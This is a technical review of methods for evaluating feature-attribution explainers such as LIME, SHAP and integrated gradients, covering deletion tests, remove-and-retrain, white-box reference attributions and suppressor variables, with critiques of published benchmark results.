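Picard and colleagues state that gradient times input, integrated gradients and occlusion are optimal for incremental deletion when features are replaced with zero, while plain slopes are optimal when noise is added. The second part of the proof seems to have the order backwards. Noise that is positive on average raises the output wherever the slope is positive, so disturbing the features with the steepest slopes first gives the worst score. Their main point still holds, because the best order depends only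 on the slopes when noise is added and on slopes times values when features are set to zero.

They also looked for a replacement that removes information without making the picture unfamiliar to the network. They measured removal by how far the classifier's logits fell, and unfamiliarity by the distance to the nearest training image in the network's internal features. Among the existing replacements, those that removed more information also produced less familiar pictures. Even when a picture contained only the replacement, the classifier often assigned it to a class with confidence, so a patch that looks empty to a person may still affect the network's output.

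Their own replacement is an image that brings activity in the network's second-to-last layer close to zero. It achieved a better trade-off, but a tester has to compute a new image for each network.

The breast MRI study, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, illustrates how much a poor replacement can hide an explainer's advantage over a random ranking. It tracked the classifier's confidence as patches were incrementally deleted, so a lower average means a better explanation. With black patches as the replacement, a random ranking scored 0.355 and six explainers scored between 0.346 and 0.358, which makes them look useless. With attention to the deleted patches blocked instead, the random ranking scored 0.512 and the same explainers scored between 0.336 and 0.417. The black value was far outside the range of intensities in the scans, which would also be true if only one patch were blacked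 out.

The study recommends blocking attention, partly because it separates the explainers better. A biased test can also do that, so better separation doesn't prove that a test is right. The stronger reason is that blocking attention leaves the patch out of the model's calculation entirely, so no artificial patch can influence the output.

### Language models and random comparisons

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, found very large gaps between the results of deleting and replacing tokens in some language models. They keep the 20% of tokens that an explainer ranks highest, and either delete the rest or replace it with text from other examples. They then measure how much of the original prediction survives, and repeat this for 50 random sets of the same size. The win rate is the share of random sets that the explainer's choice beats, so chance would give 50%.

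The widest gap came from Llama 3.2, a model with 3 billion parameters, on a task about whether one sentence follows from another:

| Explainer | Win rate, other tokens deleted | Win rate, other tokens replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Gradients | 83.7% | 83.4% |

A tester who used deletion would slightly prefer attention, while one who used replacement text would conclude that attention is worse than chance and that gradients are very good.

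This gap of 44 percentage points is an extreme case. For attention on short texts, the median gap over 21 combinations of model and dataset was only 1.7 points. On long film reviews, the gap was usually reversed, with replacement text giving higher scores than deletion. Attention in the same Llama model scored 71.3% with deletion and 91.8% with replacement text, perhaps because deletion removes most of a long review.

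Mask tokens worked worst on GPT-2, which was not trained on masked text. On 100 short film reviews, attention had a win rate of 59.8% with deletion but 12.9% when an unknown-word token replaced each removed token.

Basu and Chakraborty also report that, under deletion, explanations did worse than random in 18 of 56 combinations of model, dataset and explainer. Most of the 18 were not far below chance, with win rates as high as 49.6% and only two below 40%, the level at which their chart labels an explanation "anti-faithful".

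Keeping a fifth of a text is far more drastic than removing one word, so these numbers probably overstate the gaps in a single-deletion test. Comparing the explainer's choice with random choices is still useful in that test, because both undergo the same kind of damage and any harm that deletion does to all inputs alike cancels out. The comparison doesn't remove harm that depends on which feature is deleted. In the model $g$, for example, deleting one of the matched copies causes a jump, while deleting an unrelated third feature would not.

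Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting results for both deletion and replacement text. This also makes sense when deleting single features. If two quite different replacements give the same ranking, the ranking is probably not due to the peculiarities of either one.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a more radical solution called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It works as follows:

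1. Run the explainer on every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the pixels with the highest scores, say the top 50%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat the training five times, and do the same for other percentages and explainers.

A larger fall in accuracy counts as evidence of a better explanation. The new network was trained on altered pictures, so they no longer fall outside its training data.

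In the ROAR benchmark, a ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 76.68% on ordinary ImageNet pictures. When the researchers replaced a random 90% of the pixels, accuracy fell to 0.5%, but after retraining on such pictures it was 63.53%. Most of the drop therefore came from the pictures being unfamiliar to the model rather than from lost information. Under ROAR, plain gradients and integrated gradients did no better than a random ranking.

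However, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, the retrained network is not the one that was explained. Suppose that $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$ and that $x_2$ carries the same information as $x_1$. After the tester removes $x_1$ from the data, a new model learns to use $x_2$, and accuracy doesn't fall. ROAR would therefore give a low score to a correct explanation, even though $f$ didn't use $x_2$. ROAR also measures accuracy over a whole dataset, so it can't measure the effect of deleting a feature for one applicant.

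Later work found that an explainer's ROAR score can improve without the explainer becoming more informative. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred attribution maps with a standard filter. The filter has no access to the model, so it can't add information about the model, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. Blurring produces connected patches, and removing a connected patch destroys more of an object than removing scattered pixels does. On a dataset of bird photographs, a network retrained after removing a random half of the pixels was 71% accurate, compared with 28% after removing one random rectangle of the same area.

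A second criticism, made in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, AAAI 2026), is that ROAR removes the features with the highest scores first and so keeps those with negative scores, which counted against the predicted class. These features can still be informative. In a picture of a wolf, a patch that pushes the original network towards "husky" has a negative score for "wolf", but a retrained network can learn to recognise wolves by it. Accuracy then stays high, which makes a good explanation look bad.

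Their solution is to keep the top-scoring features and remove the rest. To stay closer to the original model, they retrain only its last layer, using 10% of the data and 10% of the training rounds, which makes the test about 100 times faster. Integrated gradients came first in their small experiments, as they expected from its theory. They treat this as support for the new test, which is a little circular, because such a test is meant to check whether the theory holds in practice. On Swin-T, an image transformer, however, integrated gradients did hardly better than random.

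### Models that can handle deletions

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, fine-tune one copy of the model on inputs with random parts removed, and use that copy to test every explainer. The random removals don't depend on any explanation, so the copy can't learn class information from the pattern of an explainer's scores. During the test, they never remove a larger share of the input than the maximum used in fine-tuning. To check the method, they added increasing amounts of random error to an explainer, which gave them versions with a known order from best to worst. On images, text and time series, F-Fidelity recovered this order better than earlier measures did.

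A single-deletion test removes only one feature at a time, so it could use the same approach with very light fine-tuning. But fine-tuning can change the result. For the model $g$, it would remove the jump to 11, which a tester with the second reading wants. For $f$, it could do harm, because if each copy of the measurement is sometimes missing during fine-tuning, the model learns to use whichever copy remains, much like $\max(x_1, x_2)$. The deletion effects at $(1,1)$ would then be $(0, 0)$ instead of the original model's $(1, 0)$.

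No second model is needed if the original is trained from the start to handle deletions. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes Steerling-8B, a language model trained to restore masked words in text, which therefore learned to treat the mask token as a sign that a word is missing. Its developers define input attribution as the effect of replacing a single feature with that token, so testing the attribution with the same deletions would be circular, as with occlusion. The measured effects are still more trustworthy than usual, because they come from the model in use and from the kind of input it was trained on.

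The loss in performance seems moderate. The developers report an average benchmark score within about 10% of the scores of open models of similar size that used roughly 2 to 16 times as much computation for training. The approach requires control over training, which a lender that buys a finished model doesn't have.

Training a model with words masked also doesn't avoid the choice between independent and conditional replacement. A model that learns to predict with words missing learns to infer them from the context, so masking a word comes close to conditional replacement. If "superb" appears twice in a review, masking either one may barely change the prediction, even if the model relied on only one of them when both were visible.

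## What counts as the right answer in a white-box check?

The tester deletes nothing in a white-box check, but still has to choose a replacement value when writing down the correct scores. Even a completely transparent model can have several reference attributions, and an explainer can match one but not another.

### The procedure

1. Take a model with a known decision process.
2. Choose an input and derive the reference attribution from that process.
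3. Run the explainer on the same input and output. A black-box explainer such as LIME or SHAP may query the model but gets no access to its formula. A gradient-based explainer also needs the slopes.
4. Score how well the explainer's result matches the reference, and repeat for many inputs.

*Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (Akhavan Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues, 2021) uses logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and turns the total into a probability. It applies the explainers to the total (the logit) because, unlike the probability, it has a separate term for each feature.

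In their small example, they train the model on the logical AND function, which is 1 only when both inputs are 1. The model learns a weight of 0.422 for each feature and a constant of 0.69. For the input $(1, 0)$, the logit is $0.69 + 0.422 \approx 1.11$, which corresponds to a probability of 0.75. The reference attribution is $(0.422, 0)$ because only the first feature adds to this output, even though both have the same weight.

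The model is wrong here, since 1 AND 0 is 0, but this doesn't matter for the check because the reference describes what the model computes.

### How well does the tester know the model?

Some models are readable after training. Besides logistic regression, these include naive Bayes, which adds up how much more likely each feature's value is in one class than in the other, and generalized additive models, which add up one curve per feature. In *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) also train networks that add the outputs of smaller networks, each of which takes only some of the features as input. The tester then knows what each small network contributes, but not how it combines its features.

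Other models need no training because someone writes the rule directly, for example by setting a network's weights by hand. Carmichael and Scheirer generate 2,000 random formulas, such as $x_1 + e^{x_4} + \log(x_1 x_4) + x_4/x_1$, which ignores two of its four features. Generating the formulas lets them vary the number of features, interactions and unused features.

Carmichael and Scheirer separate white-box checks from what they call controlled data checks, in which a tester trains a black box on designed data, because good performance doesn't guarantee that the network follows the intended reasoning. Suppose a tester invents loan records in which only income determines repayment, trains an ordinary network on them, and expects explainers to credit income. If years in the job rise and fall exactly with income in those records, the network could predict perfectly from years in the job instead,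 and an explainer that correctly reported this would fail the test.

### Coefficients or contributions?

Let $f(x) = 2x_1 + x_2$, let the input be $(1, 3)$, and let the features have averages of 0 and 3. The model could hardly be simpler, but it has at least three reasonable reference attributions:

| Reference | Scores | What the scores mean | Explainers that return it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficients | (2, 1) | Rise in output if the feature rises by 1 | Plain gradients; LIME fitted to the raw values |
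| Contributions | (2, 3) | Change in output compared with a value of zero | Gradient times input; integrated gradients from zero |
| Contributions relative to the mean | (2, 0) | Change in output compared with the average value | SHAP with independent replacement; integrated gradients from the mean |

The second feature is the less important one by its coefficient, the more important one by its contribution, and irrelevant compared with the average.

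A tester who uses one reference for every explainer can therefore decide the winner in advance. These are the Euclidean distances (the straight-line distances between the two lists of scores) for three explainers that all work perfectly:

| Reference | Gradient | Gradient times input | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficients | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Contributions | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Contributions relative to the mean | 1 | 3 | 0 |

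A model's parameters determine how much the output changes with each feature, but not the value from which to measure a contribution. For example, $2x_1 + x_2$ is the same function as $2x_1 + (x_2 - 3) + 3$. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues anticipate the objection that infinitely many lists of scores add up to the same output, but their reply that the parameters reveal the only decomposition the model uses is too strong. In the AND example, if each input is 1 half the time, the contributions relative to the mean are $(0.211, -0.211)$, so the second feature's contribution is negative instead of zero.

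Rescaling the data so that every feature has a mean of zero makes the second and third references identical. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues do this for numerical features in their main experiments, but not for yes-or-no features that encode categories.

Carmichael and Scheirer point out that LIME divides each feature by its standard deviation before fitting its linear model. If $x_1$ has a standard deviation of 1 and $x_2$ has a standard deviation of 4, LIME's coefficients for the example are $(2, 4)$, and the tester has to divide them by the standard deviations to recover $(2, 1)$.

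The default version of LIME for tables sorts each feature's values into four bins. A feature's score is the effect of being in the input's own bin rather than in another one. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, prove that on a linear model, with enough samples, this score is proportional to the feature's coefficient, and that unused features get zero. But the constant of proportionality depends on the bin, so it can differ between features. If both features in the example are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a direct calculation gives scores that match none of the three references: about 3.7 for $x_1$ and either 0.4 or −0.4 for $x_2$, depending on which side of a bin boundary the value 3 falls.

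Carmichael and Scheirer criticize earlier white-box checks for using the coefficients as the reference for both LIME and SHAP. They instead convert every explainer's scores to contributions. For LIME, they undo the scaling and multiply each score by the feature's value. For SHAP, they add each feature's average contribution to its score, which turns $(2, 0)$ into $(2, 3)$.

This conversion is correct, but it adds part of the right answer to SHAP's output. The same adjustment would turn an explainer's output of $(0, 0)$ into $(0, 3)$, which points in a similar direction to $(2, 3)$ (a cosine similarity of 0.83, where 1 is perfect). Subtracting the average contributions from the reference instead would avoid the problem and leave the Euclidean distance unchanged.

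### Dividing an interaction

A reference attribution for the product $x_1 x_2$ requires a rule for dividing credit between the two features. At $(2, 3)$, with zero as the replacement value, the output is 6, the Shapley values are $(3, 3)$, and the deletion effects are $(6, 6)$.

The size of the interaction isn't fixed either. The same function can be written as

$$x_1 x_2 = 1 + (x_1 - 1) + (x_2 - 1) + (x_1 - 1)(x_2 - 1).$$

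With 1 as the replacement value, the features contribute 1 and 2 separately, and only the last term, which is 2, is split equally between them. The Shapley values become $(2, 3)$. Two testers who both know the formula but use different replacement values could therefore disagree about whether the features are equally important.

One option is to pick a rule, such as the Shapley value, and calculate it exactly from the formula. The check then measures how well an explainer approximates Shapley values, so it is useful for finding errors in SHAP software. It can't show that Shapley values are the right scores, and it puts explainers that use a different rule at a disadvantage.

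Carmichael and Scheirer score groups of features, so they don't have to choose a rule for splitting an interaction between its features. Their algorithm, MatchEffects, links each term in the model to every explainer score that shares a feature with it and compares totals within each linked group. For $f(x) = 3x_1 + x_1 x_2 + x_3$ at $(1, 1, 1)$, the first two features form a group with a total contribution of 4, and the third forms its own group with a contribution of 1. The attributions $(3.5, 0.5, 1)$ and $(0, 4, 1)$ both match these totals exactly, so both pass perfectly.

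The second attribution is clearly wrong, because it gives $x_1$ a score of zero although $x_1$ has its own term and is also needed for the product. Groups can also grow very large. If a model contains $x_1 x_2$, $x_2 x_3$ and $x_3 x_4$, all four features end up in one group, and the check tests only whether the scores add up to the right total. Carmichael and Scheirer recognize this risk and also report how closely the model's terms and the explainer's scores cover the same features. They say the comparison would be meaningless for a model with one interaction among all its features, which they expect of most deep networks.

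### Which features does a decision tree use?

A decision tree applies a series of tests, and each result determines the next test. Suppose a lender's tree first tests whether income is high, and approves the application if it is. Otherwise it tests whether debt is low, approving the application if it is and refusing it if not. For an applicant with high income and low debt, the tree never tests debt. Carmichael and Scheirer list white-box checks that count only the features on the path to the final answer. Under those checks, the reference for this applicant contains only income.

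Now suppose another tree checks debt first, and checks income only if debt is high. It makes the same decision as the first tree for every possible applicant, but this applicant's path contains only debt. A black-box explainer gets identical outputs from the two trees, so it has no basis for treating them differently and can't match both references. The path is therefore a fair reference only for an explainer that can read the tree's structure.

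Counting every feature in the tree as used makes the two references identical. But in a large tree, the applicant's path might involve only 5 of 100 features. An explainer would then be penalized for leaving out the other 95, even though they are not on the path and deleting any one of them would not change the tree's output.

Exact Shapley values are a third option. With low income and high debt as the replacement values, they split the credit equally between income and debt in both trees. This split describes the decision rule well, but it credits debt even in the tree that never checked it.

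### Features that only cancel noise

A model can rely on a feature that has no relationship to what it predicts. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give the example of two channels in a brain recording. The first picks up the brain signal of interest and the patient's heartbeat, $x_1 = s + d$, and the second picks up only the heartbeat, $x_2 = d$. The best linear model subtracts one from the other:

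$$f(x) = x_1 - x_2 = s.$$

The two channels get weights of 1 and −1, equal in size, although the second contains none of the signal. Such a feature is called a suppressor variable, and it can even get the larger weight. In a second example, the best classifier gives a channel with no information about the class twice the weight of the informative one. The informative channel alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the class, and combining the two channels raises the correlation to 0.92.

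Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2022), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, describe a case in which the normal level of a disease marker differs between men and women, but the disease is equally common in both. A model given the patient's sex can subtract the normal level for that sex and diagnose more accurately. A doctor who sees that sex influenced the diagnosis may wrongly conclude that sex is linked to the disease, or that the model is unreliable.

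Wilming and colleagues therefore propose that a feature can be important only if it has a statistical association with the target. In their benchmark, images of 8 by 8 pixels contain a signal on the left and a distracting pattern that extends to the upper right. They train linear classifiers, whose weights anyone can read, but their reference answer includes only the pixels that contain the signal. The benchmark would penalize an explainer that returned the classifier's exact weights, because it would treat pixels in the upper right as important.

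The problem affects most common methods. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives formulas for a two-feature linear classifier and shows that gradients, LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients all credit the suppressor. A deletion test that measures the loss in accuracy also credits it. Haufe and colleagues' transformation avoids this by replacing each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output. In the heartbeat example, the second channel gets zero because the heartbeat and brain signal are unrelated.

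This reference is wrong as a test of faithfulness. The model uses the second channel, and changing that channel changes the output, so a score of zero would misdescribe what the model computes. Wilming and colleagues distinguish features that influence a model from features related to the target. Their stronger argument is about how people use explanations. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) argues that experts can't straightforwardly validate a model by checking whether its important features make sense, because a good model may use suppressors they would not expect. This is a good reason to warn users about what a faithful attribution means, but not to count the attribution as an error.

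The association criterion is also incomplete because it determines which features should get a score of zero, but not how large the other scores should be. Wilming and colleagues (2023) give formulas only for the linear case, and they acknowledge that real suppressors may carry a little information about the target, in which case the correct score is unclear.

### True to the model or true to the data?

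In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) describe independent replacement in SHAP as "true to the model" and conditional replacement as "true to the data". They argue that neither is right in general. The two methods give the same scores when features are independent, but different scores when features are correlated.

In the earlier example, $f(x) = 2x_1 + x_2$ at $(1, 3)$, suppose the features are normally distributed with standard deviations of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. Independent replacement still gives $(2, 0)$, but conditional replacement gives $(2.4, -0.4)$. Although $x_2$ is exactly average, it gets a negative attribution because it is lower than expected given the high value of $x_1$.

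Conditional replacement can credit a feature the model doesn't use, as it did with the two matching measurements. This also happens with real data. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. When they included body mass index in the explanation, it received credit because it is correlated with the features the model uses. That credit would be an error in a white-box check of what the model computes, but it could help someone looking for indirect discrimination, since a lender's model that excludes race may still depend on features that stand in for race.

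They compare the two approaches in two experiments:

- For loans, they trained a logistic regression to predict default. Each simulated applicant replaced up to ten features with their averages, in the order that the explanation ranked them. The predicted risk fell much faster with the ranking from independent replacement.
- For genes, they took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response from 40 of them plus noise. They then explained a model that tends to pick one gene from each correlated group. Conditional replacement found more of the 40 genes.

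The loan result is nearly inevitable because, for a linear model, SHAP with independent replacement gives exactly the effect of setting a feature to its mean, which is the change the experiment makes. The gene experiment compares attributions with the genes that generated the response rather than the genes in the trained model. It therefore shows that conditional replacement can help a biologist decide which genes to study, but not that it describes the model better. Chen and colleagues also found that training a model that spreads its weights over correlated genes worked about as well and took seconds rather than six hours.

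Conditional replacement doesn't solve the suppressor problem. In the heartbeat example, let the signal be 1 and the heartbeat 2, so the input is $(3, 2)$ and the output is 1. If both sources are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and the same variance, independent replacement gives scores of $(3, -2)$ and conditional replacement gives $(1.25, -0.25)$. The suppressor's score is smaller in magnitude but still not zero.

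Conditional replacement also complicates models that would otherwise be easy to check. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal, then under conditional replacement either one determines the whole output of $x_1 + x_2$. The formula has no interaction, but the decomposition contains a negative one because the two features carry the same information. In *InstaSHAP*, Enouen and Liu (2025) distinguish a model's algebraic structure from this statistical structure and choose to study the latter. A reference made by adding up the model's known terms reflects the algebraic structure, so it is unsuitable for conditional SHAP.

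A third position is that the right answer depends on what causes what. In *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), the scores for two features match those from independent replacement if the features are correlated only because of a common cause, and those from conditional replacement if each feature influences the other. This requires the tester to know the causes as well as the model. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice of replacement method "a source of controversy".

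Independent replacement is the better default for a white-box check of faithfulness because the known process is how the model computes its output, rather than how the world works. An explainer designed to be true to the data needs a reference answer calculated from both the model and the data.

### Scoring the match

Once the tester has a reference, they still have to choose how to measure agreement with it. DFKI's catalogue lists similarity scores, squared error, and precision and recall. Recall is the share of the features used by the model that the explainer finds, and precision is the share of the features found by the explainer that the model uses.

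With an unused fourth feature added to the lender's model, the reference is $(3, 2, -1, 0)$. The table compares four faulty attributions. A feature counts as found if its score is nonzero. The rank correlation uses absolute values, and a cosine distance of 0 means that two lists of scores have the same proportions and signs.

| Attribution | Recall | Precision | Rank correlation | Cosine distance | Euclidean distance |
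|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (30, 20, −10, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 33.7 |
| (3, 2, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.14 | 2 |
| (3, 2, −1, 1.5) | 1 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.07 | 1.5 |
| (1, 2, −3, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.29 | 2.8 |

Recall is the share of the features a model uses that the explainer names. It doesn't penalize the explainer for also naming features the model doesn't use, so an explainer could get perfect recall by giving every feature a nonzero score. Recall is therefore useful only along with precision or a limit on how many features the explainer may name. Either combination is sensible when the tester knows which features a model uses but has no agreed way to divide the credit among them, as with a decision tree.

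Wilming and colleagues (2022) designed their benchmark to penalize false alarms more than misses. They set a threshold at which an explainer correctly leaves out at least 90% of the unimportant pixels, then measure precision among the pixels above it. They favor precision because a classifier may not use every pixel that contains the signal, so leaving one out isn't necessarily a mistake. That reason doesn't apply when the reference is taken from the model itself, because such a reference lists exactly the features the model uses.

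Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues prefer rank correlation on absolute attribution scores because software often shows users a short list of top features. Like a single-deletion test, this measure doesn't detect errors in scale or sign. If a model doesn't use most of its features, the arbitrary order of those features can also lower every explainer's rank correlation.

Cosine distance ignores overall scale but takes signs into account. When all the scores are positive, it can be small even if the explainer ranks the features wrongly. In an example from Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues, the reference is $(0.32, 0.2, 0.42)$ and an explainer returns $(0.21, 0.3, 0.12)$, which reverses the order of the features, yet the cosine distance is only about 0.2.

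The choice of similarity measure has changed how explainers rank in published comparisons. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues found that a method based on shuffling one feature at a time ranked first by rank correlation, while LIME ranked first by cosine and Euclidean similarity. In Carmichael and Scheirer's tests, LIME swapped places with MAPLE, which also fits local linear models, when the measure changed between cosine and Euclidean distance.

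Exact error is the strictest of these scores, and a white-box check is one of the few settings where a tester can use it. It makes sense when the explainer is meant to compute a specific quantity, as SHAP is, and the tester has calculated that same quantity. An attribution of 30 is then a real error if the correct value is 3. A lender needs the right main reasons, so it should also look at precision among the top few features.

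## Do explainers recover models whose workings are known?

Explainers can often find most of the features that a transparent model uses. They do much worse at getting the order or size of the scores right. An explainer can be exactly right on one network and wrong on another that follows the same rule.

### Naming the features

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* and tested it there on readable models. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees to tell positive from negative reviews of books and DVDs, and limited both kinds of model to at most ten words for any one review. Each explainer then named up to ten words per test review and was scored on recall, the share of the words used by the model that it named.

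LIME's average recall was above 90% for both logistic regressions and decision trees on both sets of reviews. Greedy removal, a method compared with LIME, deletes the word that contributes most to the predicted class, then the next, and stops when the prediction flips or ten words are gone. It did substantially worse on decision trees than on logistic regressions because, according to Ribeiro and colleagues, changing one word at a time often had no effect on a tree's prediction.

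The lender's tree from the previous section has this problem. It approves anyone with high income, and anyone else with low debt. If an applicant has both, replacing either feature alone leaves the decision unchanged, so greedy removal has no basis for choosing between them. LIME switches off random groups of features, so some of its altered copies of the applicant lack both, which changes the decision.

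The comparison is somewhat unfair to greedy removal, though. If deleting two words flips the prediction, the method stops and returns only those two, so its recall can't exceed 20% on a review where the model used ten. LIME has no such stopping rule. High recall is also easier for LIME to reach when the model uses only four words, because LIME still selects ten. Recall doesn't measure whether LIME ranked the words correctly or gave them weights of the right size and sign.

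### Ranking the features

Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues tested the order by running LIME, SHAP and local permutation importance on logistic regression and naive Bayes models for 20 tabular datasets. Permutation importance replaces one feature with values from other cases and averages the change in output, so it is a deletion effect with the sign reversed.

The reference was each feature's contribution to the logit, which for logistic regression is its weight times its value. The average rank correlations between the absolute scores and the reference were moderate:

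| Model | LIME | SHAP | Permutation importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.63 |

No explainer was best on every dataset. On logistic regression, permutation importance did best on nine datasets, SHAP on six and LIME on five. SHAP's correlation ranged from 0.90 on a banknote dataset to −0.30 on an insurance dataset. LIME overtook permutation importance when the researchers measured similarity by cosine or Euclidean distance instead of by rank.

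Rescaling the data changed the order too. The scores above come from data in which each numerical feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The researchers also tried min-max scaling, which maps each feature's lowest value to 0 and its highest to 1, and robust scaling, which uses the median and the middle half of the values. The rank correlations for logistic regression were:

| Scaling | LIME | SHAP | Permutation importance |
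|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Min-max | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Robust | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.30 |

SHAP goes from last place to first, although the scaling hardly affected how well the models predicted. Part of the reason is probably that, under min-max scaling, a feature's weight times its value measures a contribution relative to the feature's lowest value in the data, while permutation importance still compares with typical values.

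Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues say they have no good explanation for why permutation importance did so well. Their own formulas raise the opposite question. On a logistic regression with weight $w_j$, the average change from replacing feature $j$ is

$$w_j(\bar{x}_j - x_j),$$

where $\bar{x}_j$ is the feature's mean. With standard scaling the mean is 0, so the result is $-w_j x_j$, which is the reference with its sign reversed. The rank correlation between absolute scores should therefore be exactly 1 whenever all the features are numerical. On the Pima Indians diabetes data, which has eight numerical features, it was 0.59. The calculation must have differed in some way from the published description, so these numbers are weak evidence about which explainer is best.

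### Formulas and additive models

Carmichael and Scheirer tested the sizes of the scores. Their random formulas had between 2 and 1,024 features, up to 95% of them unused, and each interaction involved at most three features. They compared five explainers:

- LIME.
- SHAP.
- SHAPR, a version of SHAP with conditional replacement.
- MAPLE, which uses a forest of decision trees to choose the cases that its local linear model should resemble.
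- Partial dependence, which plots the average output as one feature varies and reads off the value for the case at hand.

Every explainer's error grew with the number of features and interactions, and SHAP did best overall. But the averages don't all cover the same formulas, because SHAP produced explanations for 91% of the 2,000 models and LIME for only 39%. LIME often failed because its altered inputs fell outside the range where a formula is defined. It appeared to improve as the number of features grew, because the large models it could explain were the simpler ones.

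The researchers also trained models on real data: Boston house prices, the COMPAS records of reoffending, FICO's applications for home-equity credit, and small pictures of handwritten digits from MNIST. The errors are cosine distances from the known contributions, so 0 is perfect:

| Data | Model | Partial dependence | LIME | MAPLE | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | Additive curves | 0.340 | 0.709 | 0.652 | 0.001 |
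| Boston | Neural network | 0.278 | 0.182 | 0.431 | 0.001 |
| COMPAS | Additive curves | 0.821 | 0.781 | 0.863 | 0.000 |
| COMPAS | Neural network | 0.328 | 0.062 | 0.274 | 0.001 |
| FICO | Additive curves | 0.795 | 0.949 | 0.962 | 0.003 |
| FICO | Neural network | 0.761 | 0.193 | 0.270 | 0.001 |
| MNIST | Image network | 0.660 | 0.253 | 0.318 | 0.049 |

SHAP's tiny errors look like a triumph, but they follow almost entirely from its definition. If a model is a sum of one function per feature, $f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$, then SHAP with independent replacement gives feature $j$ the score

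$$\phi_j = f_j(x_j) - \overline{f_j},$$

where $\overline{f_j}$ is the average of $f_j$ over the data. The researchers add that average back before the comparison, which leaves $f_j(x_j)$, and this is also the reference. An error of 0.001 shows that the software estimated the Shapley values accurately. It is not independent evidence that Shapley values are the right scores.

The same argument applies to interactions. MatchEffects compares totals for groups of connected features, and the exact Shapley values in a group add up to the group's contribution minus its average. Exact values would therefore have no error on any of the 2,000 formulas, provided that both averages come from the same data. Carmichael and Scheirer conclude that all the explainers begin to fail when models have more interactions. For SHAP, the growing error must come from estimation, for example from using 100 background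 points to represent the whole dataset, because the way SHAP divides an interaction within a group doesn't change the group's total.

The reference puts LIME at a disadvantage for a similar reason. LIME's score for a feature is the slope of a fitted line, which the researchers multiply by the feature's value. For $f(x) = x_1^2 + x_2$ at $(1, 1)$, the true slopes are $(2, 1)$ and the contributions are $(1, 1)$, so even a perfect local fit would have a cosine distance of 0.05. Sharper curves would give larger errors. This can explain part of LIME's 0.709, but probably not all of it, since LIME also gave several features the wrong sign in its worst Boston explanation.

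The Boston dataset includes a variable computed from the proportion of Black residents in each town, and the neural network used it to predict prices. SHAP traced the variable's effect fairly closely. LIME roughly matched the variable's average contribution but not how it changed from town to town, and MAPLE missed the variable entirely. A lender who relied on MAPLE to audit a similar model would have found no sign that race affected the outcome.

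SHAPR did worse than SHAP, which surprised the researchers. This is partly expected on real data, because the reference comes from the model's own terms, while SHAPR also accounts for correlations between features. In the synthetic data, the features are independent, so the two methods' definitions agree and SHAPR's extra error must come from estimating the conditional distributions.

### Networks built to isolate one behaviour

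Instead of training a readable model, a tester can set a network's weights by hand. For *AttributionLab* (2023), for example, researchers designed the networks and the data together. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, compare their benchmark to unit tests in software engineering, where each test checks one small piece of behaviour. They pair small hand-set networks with matching tabular data. These are some of the behaviours they isolate:

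- In the conflicting-features test, one feature can cancel the effect of another. A normal temperature may lower a patient's predicted risk, but not if the patient has just taken a drug that reduces fever.
- The pertinent-negatives test uses features that matter when they are zero, such as a heart rate of 0.
- In the uncertainty test, some features add the same amount to every class's logit, which leaves the class probabilities unchanged.
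- The shattered-gradients test uses functions whose slope changes abruptly, so that a negligible change in the input can alter the attribution a lot.

Some explainers fail the heart-rate test because of their replacement value. Gradient times input gives a heart rate of zero a score of zero, whatever the slope. Integrated gradients has the same problem with a baseline of zero, but using a normal heart rate as the baseline would give the feature a nonzero score. The uncertainty test depends on which output is being explained. The shared features should get credit if the output is one logit, but not if it is the probability.

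Lee and colleagues also found a discrepancy in how a popular software library implements an attribution method. White-box checks are well suited to finding such bugs because the tester can compare each score with the value the method should return. But the benchmark has no reference attribution for arbitrary logical formulas, even though their rules are known, so it uses infidelity instead.

### Strings of letters

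Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, set the weights of four LSTMs by hand. An LSTM is a recurrent network that processes a sequence one symbol at a time, using gates to control what its memory stores, clears and outputs. One task is to decide whether a string contains any of the pairs ab, bc, cd or dc. The two letters must appear in that order but needn't be adjacent, so "acb" counts because a is followed later by b.

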